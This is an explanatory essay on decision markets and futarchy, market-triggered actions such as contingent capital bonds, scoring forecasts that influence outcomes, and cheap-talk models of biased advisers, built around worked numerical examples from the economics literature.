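dynomight also argued that no payment formula can fix the problem if the organiser refunds bets whenever the final price is too low. Suppose two traders agree that a company has an even chance of launching a product, and that if the market supports the launch, it has an 80% chance of success. They disagree about the cases in which the company will cancel it. One thinks a launch would have a 60% chance of success even then, and the other thinks it would have a 10% chance. Their overall estimates of what launching would achieve are 70% and 45%. But a refundable bet is worth the same to both of them, so its price can't distinguish the two beliefs.

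This argument is sound, and similar to Othman and Sandholm's proof that nobody can strictly reward honesty about actions that are never taken, but it depends on the refunds. Under Chen and colleagues' weighted payments, with a 95/5 rule and no refunds, a contract on B pays about $1.05 in the 95% of good-coin cases where she flips B, and nothing if B is the bad coin. The contract is therefore worth exactly 59 cents, even before the reveal.

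The company could still make the right decision despite this argument. It needs to know whether launching is better than cancelling, given everything traders know when it decides, and it can judge this without knowing how the product would have performed in circumstances where launching was obviously a bad idea.

In January 2026, another critic argued that a market can produce the bias by itself, without a trick coin or scheduled news. Suppose someone proposes to spend half a billion dollars on a bronze bull in Times Square. It is a waste of money, but traders believe that the market would approve it only if the economy were strong. An index of national welfare might then look like this:

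| | Strong economy | Weak economy | Average |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Build the bull | 115 | 75 | 95 |
| Don't build it | 120 | 80 | 100 |

The bull lowers welfare by five points whatever the state of the economy. But if approval is a sign of a strong economy and rejection a sign of a weak one, the approval market trades at 115 and the rejection market at 80, so futarchy approves the bull. The critic concludes that futarchy can't both reward traders for causal knowledge and act on it.

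A small trader can't profit by betting against the belief. If she buys a rejection contract at 80 and the market approves the bull, she gets her money back. If the market rejects the bull, that is probably because other traders had bad news about the economy.

But a trader rich enough to change the decision knows that her own money, not bad news, caused the rejection. If she thinks the economy is equally likely to be strong or weak, she values the rejection contract at 100 and the approval contract at 95. Shortly before a known closing time, she can sell approval contracts until their price falls below 100, and buy rejection contracts at a slightly higher price that is still below 100. The bull is then rejected, the organiser voids her sales, and she expects a profit on her purchases. The belief can therefore persist in a market of small traders, or when everyone expects more news, but letting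 prices decide doesn't make it inevitable. Chen and colleagues' scheme is a counterexample to the critic's general conclusion, although it requires the organiser to build a bull occasionally.

### Closing the gap between price and decision

Hanson's main remedies aim to stop a decision from resting on information that the prices don't yet contain.

Hanson's Overcoming Bias post *Decision Selection Bias* considers a company deciding whether to dismiss its chief executive. Suppose its shares will be worth $100 if she goes. If she stays, there is a 60% chance they will be worth $80 and a 40% chance they will be worth $120. Traders know only these odds, which make the shares worth $96 on average if she stays, so on their information she should go. But if the board knows which value is correct and will keep her only if it is $120, shares conditional on keeping her trade at $120, and the prices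 favour keeping her. Hanson built his own version as a worst case, and in most of the other cases he plots, the bias doesn't change which choice the prices favour. He also concedes that the model assumes the decision maker knows an implausible amount.

He suggests either letting the market decide or getting the decision maker's information into the prices. If the board promises to follow the prices whatever it knows, the price for keeping the chief executive falls to $96 and the company dismisses her, leaving its shares worth $100. But if the board could use what it knows, the shares would be worth $108 on average.

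The board can get unbiased prices and still benefit from what it knows only if it publishes that knowledge or lets informed people trade. Publishing is more dependable, because a director with bad news about the leading option may earn nothing by selling it. Her sales could change the decision and void her bets.

Hanson would also announce the moment of decision just before it comes, which solves the problem of the random close. If the organiser says that she will read the prices in ten minutes and that there will be no reveal before then, B is worth 59 cents and A wins. He recommends measuring prices over a short, known period and paying more for information just before it, so that news comes out early. However, a very short period makes it easier for one trader to distort the measured price, while a longer one leaves more time for news to arrive.

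When the decision date is uncertain, Hanson proposes splitting the decision into a series of choices. At each step, traders would price the options of flipping A now, flipping B now, or waiting. A bet on flipping B now counts only if the organiser does so immediately, so later news can't affect which bets survive, and the contract is worth 59 cents. If waiting gives her an even chance of learning B's nature before she has to choose, it leads to heads about 72% of the time, so waiting should have the highest price. This works well for the coins, but a decision that could fall on any of 30 days would need up to 90 conditional markets, each with enough traders to produce a meaningful price.

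### Rejecting some accepted changes at random

Hanson thinks it is much cheaper to abandon a planned change at random than to make an unwanted one, so he suggests that a futarchy randomly reject about 5% of the changes it would otherwise accept. He says this should give good estimates of what happens without a change, but estimates of what happens with one might still be biased.

The bronze bull example shows why a few random rejections aren't enough. Suppose the economy is equally likely to be strong or weak, and the market approves the bull only when it is strong. Out of 100 cases, the market rejects the bull in the 50 with a weak economy, and the organiser randomly rejects it in 2.5 of those with a strong one. The random rejections raise average welfare after a rejection only from 80 to about 82, while the correct figure is 100. The approval price stays at 115, so the market still favours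 the bull by a wide margin. Random rejections would correct the ordinary rejection price only if they made up the majority of rejections, which would mean that the organiser accepted nearly everything.

A reader of Overcoming Bias asked whether bets would have to be conditional on the random draw for this to work, and they would. A market that counted only random rejections would trade at 120, because the organiser makes those rejections only when the economy is strong. Comparing 120 with the approval price of 115 correctly shows that the bull does harm. Both prices still apply only to strong economies, but the difference between them is the effect of the bull in the cases where market prices would lead to it being built. The market for random rejections would settle only 2.5% of the time, so it would need larger stakes to attract traders.

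Hanson has also described a scheme, much like dynomight's 20-sided die, that corrects both prices. The decision maker lets a coin toss decide only if two dice both show one. Bets conditional on that roll give prices of 95 for building the bull and 100 for not building it, which are the correct averages. She would make a change at random about once in 72 decisions.

These methods work only if whoever takes the action agrees to randomise. A reader of *No, Futarchy Doesn't Have an EDT Flaw* gives the example of someone who wants to know how a lawsuit from Apple would turn out but can't make Apple sue at random. The Democrats would have the same problem estimating the effect of Platner's withdrawal if the decision were his.

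### Betting on a later price

Scott Alexander proposed another way around the problem in January 2026, in *Mantic Monday*, a column on his blog Astral Codex Ten. He would open markets on how the economy will do under each party, and secondary markets on what the prices in those markets will be the day before the election.

In his example, there is a 25% chance that someone strikes oil before the election. Without oil, the economy will grow by 5% under the Democrats and 2% under the Republicans, and each party has an even chance of winning. With oil, it will grow by 10% under the Democrats and 7% under the Republicans, and the Republicans have a 90% chance of winning. Either way, growth is three points higher under the Democrats. But oil is more likely to have been found if the Republicans win, so ordinary conditional markets give growth estimates of about 5.3% for the Democrats and 3.9% for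 the Republicans, a difference of only 1.4 points.

By the day before the election, everyone will know about the oil, and the prices will be either 10% for the Democrats and 7% for the Republicans, or 5% and 2%. Today's secondary markets should therefore predict averages of 6.25% and 3.25%, which gives the correct difference. The method works because secondary bets settle no matter who wins, so traders have to consider every possible state of the economy. It would also work for the two coins. After the reveal, B's price will be $1 with 59% probability and zero otherwise, so a secondary contract should cost 59 cents. The derivative markets on Manifold didn't correct the main prices, but Alexander's method doesn't require this, because people would read the secondary prices instead.

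Alexander acknowledges that hidden information could still cause trouble. For example, many voters might be doing well and vote Republican as a result, before any statistic shows that the economy is strong. His scheme lets people see today what a well-timed market would show later, but it can't correct a bias that remains in the later market.

The scheme also creates a new opportunity for manipulation, because the secondary bets pay out according to a price in the primary markets. Suppose one party has only a 2% chance of winning on the eve of the election. Someone with a large secondary position could move that party's conditional price with bets that the organiser would refund 98% of the time. The scheme is also better suited to informing a decision with a fixed date than to triggering one. If the secondary price triggered an early decision, the primary markets might end before the secondary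 bets were due to settle.

### Proposers who leave good news unresolved

Hanson bases his view that the bias seldom matters on examples that nobody chose in order to win approval, whereas people who submit proposals to a decision market can choose ones that benefit from the bias. Distbit, quoted by a reader on Overcoming Bias, compares the effect to a financial option because bad news cancels the action and the bets on it, while good news makes the bets more valuable. A proposer could exploit this just by announcing that important information will come out while the market is open.

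Suppose an agency offers a company an advertising campaign for $1 million. If a certain film star agrees to appear, the campaign will bring in $3 million, for a net gain of $2 million. Otherwise it will bring in nothing. There is a 20% chance that she will agree, so the campaign would lose $400,000 on average. If the agency asked her first, the company could wait for her answer and approve the campaign only if she said yes, which would gain it $400,000 on average.

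Instead, the agency submits the proposal before it has her answer. The company might close the market at any time, and there is a 75% chance that the answer will come first. If it does, the company will approve the campaign only if she has agreed, which happens in 15% of all cases. In the 25% of cases where the market closes first, the company follows the price. If the price favours approval, the average gain in the cases where the company approves the campaign is

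(0.15 × $2 million − 0.25 × $0.4 million) ÷ 0.40 = $500,000.

So the market approves a campaign that would lose $400,000 on average, because its price includes good news that may not arrive in time. The agency's chance of getting the contract rises from 20% to 40%, and the company's average gain falls from $400,000 to $200,000. Nobody has traded dishonestly, and the agency has spent nothing to move the price.

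A fixed closing time would remove the agency's advantage if the company used only the final price, but an average over several days could still include the earlier optimistic prices. Hanson's option to wait would also help, because approving the campaign immediately would be worth −$400,000, while waiting for the answer would be worth $300,000. The simplest defence is to refuse to open a market until the agency has the star's answer. But the company would then need someone to review proposals and notice what was missing, and that person would have considerable power over which proposals reached the market.

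## Can a forecast be trusted when the action it triggers changes the outcome?

A decision maker can act on a single forecast of the outcome instead of running a conditional market for every action, but the forecast then has to account for her response to it. In an example from Othman and Sandholm's 2010 paper, she works hard on a project only if the market price implies a chance of success below 50%, and hard work guarantees success. Suppose the project will fail otherwise. If a contract that pays $1 for success closes at 40 cents, she works hard, the project succeeds and the sellers lose money. If it closes at 60 cents, she relaxes, the project fails and the buyers lose money. Nobody trades, because the losing side of any trade could have foreseen its loss.

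The market fails because no price is still correct after she has responded to it. If the project had a 70% chance without hard work, a price of 70 cents would be correct, because she would leave the project alone. A correct price would also exist if she responded gradually. Suppose the project needs hard work to succeed, and the chance that she works hard is 100% at a price of zero and falls steadily to zero at $1. At 50 cents she works hard half the time, the project succeeds half the time, and the price is correct. At least one price will be correct as long as her response has no sudden jumps, but a trigger is designed to create a jump, so a correct price isn't guaranteed.

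### When a rescue hides the reason for it

Company directors face a similar problem if they use the share price to decide whether to replace the chief executive. Suppose the shares would be worth $3.50 under the current one, and a successor would add $2. A fight with him would hurt the directors personally, so they want to replace him only if the shares would otherwise be worth less than $5. If traders expect the directors to replace him, the price is $5.50. But the price is also $5.50 if the shares are worth that much with him in charge, so the directors can't tell from the price whether he should go.

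*Market-Based Corrective Actions* (Bond, Goldstein and Prescott, 2009) shows that directors with no information of their own have no consistent way to base their decisions on the share price. If a bad company and a better one had the same price, the directors would have to treat them alike, and their shares would then be worth different amounts. If every company had a different price, the directors would know exactly when to act, and the $3.50 and $5.50 companies would again trade at the same price. The paper interprets this contradiction as a breakdown of trade, in which dealers stop quoting prices because they would lose money. It also cites evidence that weaker banks' debt rose in price after unexpectedly poor ratings from examiners, as one would expect if investors took a bad rating as a sign that help was coming.

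The directors can solve the problem if they have their own estimate of the shares' value without a change, and its error is always less than $1. The two companies that trade at $5.50 differ in that value by $2, so the estimate rules one of them out. But if the estimate is barely accurate enough, the directors may still act too often. If traders think the directors might replace a chief executive whose shares are worth $5.20, the price of those shares rises towards that of a company in worse condition, and the directors can no longer tell the two apart. The share price is therefore most useful to directors who have already investigated the company themselves.

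The directors could also watch the prices of the company's shares and debt together, or publish their own estimate before trading starts. According to Bond and colleagues, either step prevents mistakes when the directors' estimate is fairly good, but neither is enough when it is poor. In theory, a separate market on whether the directors will replace the chief executive works however little they know, because it shows them how to read the share price. A price of $5.50 means that he should go if traders are sure he will be replaced, but that he should stay if they are sure he won't. The separate market needs an action that outsiders can verify, and a dismissal is easier to verify than private pressure from shareholders.

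A price is informative only if companies in different conditions have different prices, and announcing a trigger in advance doesn't guarantee this. Bond and colleagues prove that, to keep prices different, the directors must depart from their preferred decisions over a range of share values at least as wide as the effect of the action, which is $2 here. For example, they could always replace the chief executive if the shares would otherwise be worth $3.90 or less, never do so above $6.10, and reduce the probability steadily in between. But all the companies in between would trade between $5.90 and $6.10, so a pricing error of 10 cents would change the chance of a dismissal by 50 percentage points.

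Traders may also have less reason to look for bad news if they expect someone to act on it. A speculator who bets on a bank's decline can lose money if her trades lead the government to rescue it. Bond and Goldstein (2009), in *Using Market Prices as a Guide for Government Intervention*, argue that when a government learns from prices, speculators can have less incentive to trade on what they know, which makes prices less informative.

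### Selling shares to stop an investment

A trader who knows nothing can also profit by misleading the decision maker. Goldstein and Guembel (2008), in *Manipulation and the Allocational Role of Prices*, study a firm that uses trading in its own shares to learn about a possible investment. Suppose the investment adds $12 a share in good conditions and loses $10 in bad ones, and the two are equally likely. The investment is then worth $1 a share on average, so the firm would make it if it learned nothing more. A certain speculator has a 95% chance of knowing the conditions, and other people's random trades make hers hard to detect.

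Even when the speculator knows nothing, she can sell short, which means selling a borrowed share in the hope of replacing it more cheaply later. If a random purchase hides her sale, the part of the share price due to the investment is about $4.13, well above $1, because everyone expects informed trading to warn the firm if conditions are bad. She then sells a second share. If the firm notices the selling, it concludes that conditions are probably bad and cancels the investment. The share price loses the $4.13, which becomes her profit on the first share. If another random purchase hides the second sale, the firm goes ahead, and she expects to make $3.13. If the firm notices her first sale, the price drops immediately and she makes nothing. Over all three cases, she expects to gain about $1.27.

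About $1.04 of this comes from selling at a price that reflects an expectation that the market will guide the firm well, when she knows she has no guidance to give. The other 22 cents comes from making the firm cancel a sound investment, which lowers the firm's value by the same amount per share on average. She had no stake in the decision until her first sale, so asking traders to declare their interests in advance would not have exposed her.

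The speculator can't profit in the same way by buying shares. Suppose the investment would lose $1 a share on average, so the firm will cancel it unless trading suggests conditions are good. The speculator could buy shares and lead the firm to invest, but she would then own part of a firm that had made a bad investment. She would also have overpaid, because the price reflected traders' expectation that the market would help the firm choose well. Misleading the firm in either direction lowers its value, and only a short seller gains from that. A supplier hoping to sell the firm equipment might still buy shares to get the investment approved, if the order was worth more to her than the loss on the shares.

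Goldstein and Guembel suggest that a moderate charge for short selling could deter uninformed sellers without deterring informed ones, who expect to earn more. The firm could also commit to going ahead after moderate selling and cancelling only after heavy selling. This would expose uninformed sellers to losses, but the firm would sometimes ignore a genuine warning.

### Bonds that turn into shares

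After the 2008 financial crisis, several economists proposed that banks issue *contingent capital*, bonds that convert into shares when the bank gets into trouble, so that its debt falls without a public bailout. Accounting figures had shown little sign of the coming crisis, so the economists wanted a market trigger, under which the bonds would convert automatically when the bank's share price fell below a set level.

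*On the Design of Contingent Capital with Market Trigger* (Sundaresan and Wang, 2010) gives an example in which two opposite forecasts are both self-fulfilling. A bank has one share, owes $90 to ordinary lenders and $10 to holders of a convertible bond, and has assets worth $106 on the day the debts are due. The bond converts into three new shares if the share price is $5 or less. If investors expect no conversion, the share is worth 106 − 90 − 10 = $6, so the bond doesn't convert. If they expect conversion, the $16 left after paying the ordinary lenders is divided among four shares worth $4 each, so the bond converts.

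If the bond instead converts into one new share and the assets are worth $104, no share price is consistent. Without conversion, the share is worth $4, which triggers conversion. With conversion, each of the two shares is worth $7, which doesn't trigger it.

Where two prices are possible, people have a reason to push the market towards the one they prefer. Shareholders would buy to keep the price above $5. Bondholders would sell short to force it down, and could then replace the borrowed shares with the new ones they received. Sundaresan and Wang point to a similar fight in 1994–95 over options that paid out if Venezuelan government bonds reached a certain price. A fund that owned the options bought the bonds, while the investment bank that had sold it the options tried to hold the bond price down. About a fifth of the bonds changed hands and the price rose by 10%.

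Converting the bond into two shares would remove the problem on the day the debts are due, because two shares at the $5 trigger price are worth $10, the same as the bond. Before then, the bond's market value varies, so the number of shares would have to vary with it. Sundaresan and Wang concluded that there is a single equilibrium price only if conversion at the trigger transfers no value between shareholders and bondholders. Without such a transfer, regulators could not use conversion to punish shareholders for a bank's risky behaviour, which was one of the idea's attractions.

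That conclusion was too strong. Pennacchi and Tchistyi (2019) found an error in the main theorem of the version that Sundaresan and Wang published in 2015, and showed that there can be a single price even when conversion penalises shareholders. *Market-Triggered Contingent Capital with Incomplete Information* also derives a single outcome for a bank whose investors each have private information about its assets. The two-price example still holds for a market that opens once, but it is a poor guide to markets where investors trade continuously and can see the trigger approaching.

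By late 2011, no bank had issued a bond that converts on a market trigger, so economists tested the idea in the laboratory. In *An Experimental Analysis of Contingent Capital with Market-Price Triggers* (2013), Davis, Korenok and Prescott had participants trade a share with an underlying value between $2 and $8. Conversion was desirable if the value was below $5, and it either added $2 to the share's value or subtracted $2. In theory, if conversion subtracts $2, a fixed $5 trigger allows two prices for underlying values from $5 up to $7. If conversion adds $2, no price is consistent for values from $3 up to $5. Other sessions replaced the fixed trigger with a participant acting as a regulator, who decided whether to convert after seeing the price. Some of these sessions also had a market on whether the regulator would convert. According to Prescott, 424 undergraduates took part in the tests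 of the fixed trigger and the regulator.

With a fixed trigger, prices followed underlying values less closely than in a market without conversion, and many conversion decisions were wrong. Regulators made mistakes over an even wider range of values, including when conversion hurt shareholders, although they should then have been able to infer everything they needed from the price. The extra market, a remedy that works perfectly in theory, made prices more informative and narrowed the range of values where mistakes occurred, but it did little to reduce their overall number.

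In a later experiment, Davis and Prescott (2017) found that regulators made fewer mistakes than a fixed trigger when conversion hurt shareholders, especially if the regulators had some information of their own. When conversion helped shareholders, the fixed trigger did better in the same conditions. The 2013 experiment left the bonds out of the market, so it couldn't test whether bondholders would drive down the share price to force a conversion.

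### Warnings that prevent what they warn of

A board that hires extra programmers when forecasters warn that its software project may be late gives those forecasters a reason to lie. Suppose it hires the programmers if the forecast chance of late delivery reaches 30%, and pays one engineer for her forecast using the usual quadratic score on a $1,000 scale. She believes the chance is 20% without extra help and 10% with it. If she reports 20%, the board does nothing and she expects $840. If she reports 30%, the board hires them, the chance falls to 10% and she expects $870. She expects to gain $30 from a false alarm, even if she doesn't care whom the board hires. On-time delivery won't expose her, because an honest warning that worked would also lead to it.

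The same payment discourages serious warnings. If she believes the chance of a delay is 70% without help and 10% with it, reporting 70% leads the board to send help, which will probably prevent the delay, and she earns only $550 on average. She too does best by reporting exactly 30%. The board gets the same forecast whether the project has serious problems or hardly any, so it can't tell how many programmers to hire.

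The board could pay a flat fee for forecasts that lead it to act, instead of scoring them. But an engineer who wanted more colleagues could then report 90% without any risk to her score. Asking for separate forecasts with and without the extra programmers would at least make the question clear, although the board could check only one of them.

### Scoring forecasts that influence events

*Performative prediction* is the study of forecasts that influence what they predict. Brown and McCormick give the example of an election in which voters respond to predictions of the result. One might hope that a proper scoring rule would lead a forecaster to the number that will be correct once everyone has reacted to it. In general it doesn't. If f(r) is the chance of the event after she reports r, her expected quadratic penalty is

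(r − f(r))² + f(r)(1 − f(r)).

Her report now affects the second term as well as the first, so she may accept some error in exchange for making the event easier to predict.

Suppose a bank has a 20% chance of failing if the forecast is zero, and each percentage point added to the forecast frightens enough depositors to raise that chance by half a point. A forecast of 40% would be correct, because it would raise the chance of failure to 40%, and it would earn the forecaster $760 on average. But her expected penalty is 0.2 + 0.1r, where r is her forecast, so she does best by reporting zero. She then earns $800 on average, even though the true chance of failure is 20%. Her lie helps the bank, but it would mislead a regulator who needed to know how much emergency cash to prepare.

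For events that either happen or don't, a different proper scoring rule can bring her report as close as the regulator likes to the correct one, provided that a one-point change in the forecast always moves the chance by less than some fixed fraction of a point. One such rule pays, in suitable units,

e^(Kr) × (1 + K(1 − r)) if the event happens, and

e^(Kr) × (1 − Kr) if it doesn't.

If her best report r isn't at either extreme, it exceeds the resulting chance by f′(r)/K, where f′(r) is the number of points the chance moves when the forecast rises by one point. With K at 20, the bank's forecaster would report 45%, and the chance of failure would be 42.5%. With K at 50, she would report 42%, and the chance would be 41%. But even with K at 20, the rule penalizes a small error in a forecast near 90% nearly nine million times as heavily as the same error near 10%, so it gives her almost no reason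 to be accurate about unlikely events.

A trigger doesn't meet the condition, because a tiny change in the forecast at the threshold can change the chance of late delivery by many percentage points. If the engineer believes the chance is 70% without help and 10% with it, she expects a forecast below 30% to leave it at 70%, and a forecast of 30% or more to trigger help and lower it to 10%. No forecast is correct after the board responds, so no scoring rule can reward her for giving a correct one.

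## What can be learned from a biased adviser who is not scored?

Many advisers whose forecasts determine decisions are not paid for accuracy. Regulators don't pay members of drug and vaccine advisory panels by Brier score, and banks don't pay their analysts that way either. Economists call such advice *cheap talk*. The listener can't verify it, and the adviser faces no direct penalty for lying. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) showed that a decision maker can still learn something from an adviser with a stake in the decision, and that how much depends on how far their preferences differ.

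### Why only ranges are believable

Suppose a city is deciding how many sandbags to buy. The right amount is between 0 and 1, where 1 is a full stock, and the city considers every amount equally likely. A flood engineer knows the right amount but always wants the city to buy 0.05 more, because people would blame her for a flood but not for waste. The city's loss is the square of the gap between what it buys and the right amount. The engineer's loss is the square of the gap between what the city buys and the amount she wants.

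The adviser can't credibly report the exact amount. If the city believed her, she would add 0.05 to every report. If the city subtracted 0.05 to compensate, she would add 0.10, and so on. But she can credibly report a range, because claiming the next range up would usually make the city buy more than even she wants.

Let one range run from θ₀ to θ₁ and the next from θ₁ to θ₂. If the city knows only the range, it buys the midpoint. When the right amount is exactly θ₁, the engineer must be indifferent between the two midpoints, or she would misreport amounts close to the boundary. The amount she wants, θ₁ + b, must therefore lie halfway between them:

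θ₁ + b = ½ × [(θ₀ + θ₁)/2 + (θ₁ + θ₂)/2].

This simplifies to θ₂ = 2θ₁ − θ₀ + 4b, the form that Wolitzky (2024) gives in *Lecture 4*, from an MIT game theory course. Each range must therefore be 4b longer than the one below it.

With b at 0.05, each range is 0.2 longer than the one before. If there are three and the shortest has length x, then x + (x + 0.2) + (x + 0.4) = 1, so x is 0.133. The ranges end at 0.133, 0.467 and 1, and the city buys 0.067, 0.3 or 0.733. A fourth range is impossible, because the extra lengths alone would add up to 1.2, which is more than the total of 1. The engineer's low reports are the most precise, since they go against her interest.

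*Cheap Talk* (Dean, 2017) derives the general condition that N ranges are possible only if 2bN(N − 1) is less than 1. The table shows how quickly precision falls as the bias grows. The typical error is the square root of the city's average loss.

| Bias b | Most ranges possible | Cut points between ranges | Typical error |
|---:|---:|---|---:|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.02, 0.09, 0.19, 0.33, 0.51, 0.74 | 0.06 |
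| 0.05 | 3 | 0.13, 0.47 | 0.13 |
| 0.10 | 2 | 0.30 | 0.18 |
| 0.20 | 2 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | None | 0.29 |

Once the bias reaches a quarter of the scale, the engineer can convey nothing. At any bias, she may also convey less than the bias allows. If the city ignores her reports, she has no reason to make them informative, so the city has no reason to start listening.

The engineer gains nothing from her reputation for exaggeration. The city still buys the right amount on average, so she does not get her extra 0.05, and the imprecision hurts her as much as it hurts the city. She would therefore commit to honest reporting if she could.

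The city may do better by letting her decide. According to Wolitzky, the best arrangement when the bias b is below one half is to let the adviser choose any amount up to 1 − b. With b at 0.05, she would buy 0.05 too much most of the time, and the typical error would fall from 0.13 to about 0.05. But the city would have to promise not to correct her choice, even though it would know she had bought too much.

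### When there are only two actions

A reported probability loses most of its detail when it can lead to only two actions. Suppose rain in the park would cost the mayor $10,000 and renting a hall costs $3,000, so she should rent the hall if the chance of rain is at least 30%. She initially considers every chance of rain equally likely. Her forecaster, whom she doesn't score, is a cautious friend who would rent the hall at 20%.

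The friend cares only about which action the mayor takes, so she reports a high number if she believes the chance is above 20% and a low one otherwise. It makes no difference whether the high number is 45% or 90%. The mayor can infer that the chance averages 60% after a high report and 10% after a low one, so she follows the advice. This is a mistake only when the true chance is between 20% and 30%. Compared with always renting the hall, knowing the true chance would save the mayor $450 on average, and her friend's advice saves her $400.

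The advice becomes useless if the friend wants the hall whatever the weather, and it can also be useless if the friend's bias is milder. Suppose the mayor's threshold is 80% and her friend's is 50%. A high report then implies an average chance of 75%, which is below the mayor's threshold, so she disregards it.

When a single adviser is not scored, a binding trigger based on her forecast lets her make the decision. If the mayor had promised to rent the hall whenever her friend's forecast reached 80%, the mayor could no longer disregard the forecast. The friend would then report 80% whenever she believed the chance was above 50%. Raising the trigger to 95% wouldn't help, because the friend could report 95% without penalty too.

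### Consulting a second adviser

The city might hope to learn more by consulting two engineers. *A Model of Expertise* (Krishna and Morgan, 1999) studies two advisers who both know the right amount and speak publicly, one after the other, to a decision maker who knows their biases.

If both advisers want too much, consulting the second doesn't help. In Krishna and Morgan's example, one adviser has a bias of 1/40 and the other 1/9. The typical error is 0.09 if the decision maker consults only the less biased adviser, 0.18 if she consults only the more biased one, and about 0.16 in the best outcome where both advisers' messages matter. The less biased adviser can exaggerate slightly, confident that the other will support the exaggeration, so the decision maker does best to ignore the more biased one.

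Opposed biases are much more useful. Suppose the first engineer wants the city to buy 0.1 less than the right amount and the second wants it to buy 0.1 more. The city follows the first engineer unless the second names an amount at least 0.2 higher, in which case it follows the second. If the right amount is 0.5 and the first engineer says so, the second can't gain by objecting, because she wants 0.6 and would have to name at least 0.7. If the first engineer says 0.45, the second can get 0.65, which she prefers. The first engineer then gets a larger purchase than if she had been honest.

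This reveals the exact amount if it is below 0.8. Above 0.8, the city learns only that the right amount is in that range, because the scale leaves too little room for an objection. The typical error is 0.03, compared with 0.18 if the city consults either engineer alone. The published version, *A model of expertise* (2001), shows that allowing a rebuttal can reveal the right amount in every case. However, if both advisers are so biased that each always wants an extreme purchase, consulting them together reveals nothing.

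The city learns so much only because it knows both biases and treats an objection as evidence. A plain average of the two reports would ignore both the biases and the information in an objection. *Competition, preference uncertainty, and jamming* (Minozzi and Woon, 2016) reports a laboratory experiment in which two senders' preferences were private. The senders consistently exaggerated, and over time they exaggerated more and communication broke down.

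### Asking each adviser about something else

Biased advisers can also be useful when a decision has several parts. Suppose the city has to buy sandbags and pumps. One adviser wants too many sandbags but is neutral about pumps, and the other wants too many pumps but is neutral about sandbags. The city can ask the first adviser about pumps and the second about sandbags.

Battaglini (2002), in *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk*, shows that this idea works quite generally, however large the biases are. If an adviser wants one extra unit of each item, the city can ask her about the difference between the two amounts, which her bias doesn't affect. If the two advisers' biases don't lie along the same line, their answers to such questions together reveal the right amounts of both items.

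The result is fragile because the items are rarely independent. Suppose the right amounts of sandbags and pumps can never add up to more than 1. The adviser who wants more sandbags then has a reason to understate the need for pumps, to leave room for a larger order of sandbags. Wolitzky describes a result by Attila Ambrus and Satoru Takahashi that, when the possible answers fill a smooth, bounded region, even a tiny chance that an adviser is mistaken rules out full honesty. There is even less scope for this method when a trigger is based on one probability, because there is only one question to ask.

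### Polls that set policy

A bigger pool can discourage lying when forecasters are scored, but it encourages lying when they aren't. Morgan and Stocken (2008), in *Information Aggregation in Polls*, show that everyone may answer honestly in a small poll that sets policy, but not in a large one.

Suppose the city wants to buy sandbags in proportion to the share of its streets that will flood. It asks n residents from randomly chosen streets whether their street is at risk. If every share is equally likely beforehand and k residents say yes, the city's best estimate is (k + 1)/(n + 2). Every resident wants the city to buy 0.05 more than that.

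In a poll of n people, a false yes raises the purchase by 1/(n + 2). With three people, that is 0.2, so a liar would overshoot the amount she wants by 0.15 instead of falling short by 0.05. With 98 people, it is only 0.01, which brings the purchase a little closer to the amount she wants. Lying helps her once 1/(n + 2) is less than 0.1, so honest answers can be sustained only in polls of up to eight people.

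Large polls can still be informative if people sort themselves into centrists, who answer truthfully, and extremists, who don't. Suppose 30% of residents always say yes, 30% always say no and the other 40% are honest. If 54% say yes, the true share is (0.54 − 0.30)/0.40, or 60%. The correction magnifies the sampling error, so a poll of 1,000 people with an apparent margin of about three points has a real margin of nearly eight. Morgan and Stocken construct estimators that allow for this behaviour, and find that ordinary polling statistics give biased results and the wrong margin of error. But to use this kind of correction, a city needs to know roughly how many extremists there are.

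If the city promises to adopt a plain average instead, it can't make any correction. Suppose five officials want it to spend 40%, 50%, 60%, 70% and 80% of a budget on flood defences, and it adopts the average of whatever they tell it. The two who want the least report zero and the other three report 100%. The average is 60%, and none of them can bring it closer to what they want by changing their report. Rausser, Simon and Zhao call this "rational exaggeration" in *Rational Exaggeration in Information Aggregation Games*.

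People may also answer a poll strategically when it has no direct effect on policy. Burke and Taylor (2008), in *What's in a poll?*, find that respondents have a reason to misreport their preferences before an election if the electorate is large or voting is burdensome, because the published poll result affects who votes.

### Reputation as a substitute for payment

An adviser who isn't paid for accuracy may still want to be known for it. But the forecast that makes an adviser look well informed differs from the best forecast. *The strategy of professional forecasting* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2006) analyses forecasters who want to convince the market that they have good information.

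Suppose everyone expects inflation of 2%. A forecaster's private information points to 4% and is as reliable as the common expectation, so her honest forecast is 3%. Clients who trust her to be honest will infer that her information pointed to 4%. But she expects inflation to be about 3%, so she will look better informed if they think her information pointed to 3%. She therefore forecasts 2.5%, which is what an honest forecaster would say if her information pointed to 3%.

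Clients who understand this won't take her numbers at face value, and she won't be able to convey her exact belief. In Ottaviani and Sørensen's equilibrium, forecasts are imprecise rather than systematically too close to the common expectation. As with the flood engineer, the distortion leaves everyone with less information even when it misleads nobody.

The incentive is especially harmful when a warning would be surprising. Suppose a board thinks a project has a 90% chance of being on time. A consultant has private information that is right 70% of the time, and it points to a delay. Combining this with the board's expectation gives a 21% chance of delay, twice what the board believes. But the project will still probably be on time, so if the board judges her by whether her information proves right, she does better to pretend it was favourable. The board then doesn't get the warning, even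 if it would have acted on a 20% chance of delay. A proper scoring rule would reward her for reporting 21%.

In *Looking into Crystal Balls*, Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani tested this kind of reputation in the laboratory. As the theory predicts, people reported more truthfully when the outcome was more uncertain and when evaluators expected honesty. A Newswise summary of the study recommends judging experts by how accurate they prove to be, not just by their advice. That helps, but the consultant's problem shows that how the board measures accuracy also matters.

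Competition creates the opposite distortion. *Forecasters' Objectives and Strategies* (Marinovic, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2011) includes contests for the most accurate forecast in the same framework. If only the winner gets attention, a forecaster who agrees with the crowd shares the credit when the crowd is right, so she has a reason to exaggerate whatever sets her apart.

### More honesty than the theory allows

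In experiments, people tell the truth more often than they would if they cared only about money. A small game in Blume, Lai and Lim's survey *Strategic Information Transmission* (2017) illustrates this. The state is high, middle or low with equal probability. The adviser earns 8 if the listener's action matches the state and 9 if it is one step too high, while the listener earns 8 and 5 in those cases. In the informative equilibrium, the adviser says "high" in both the high and middle states, and the listener earns 7 on average. An adviser who sometimes admits that the state is middle therefore tells the listener more than the theory predicts.

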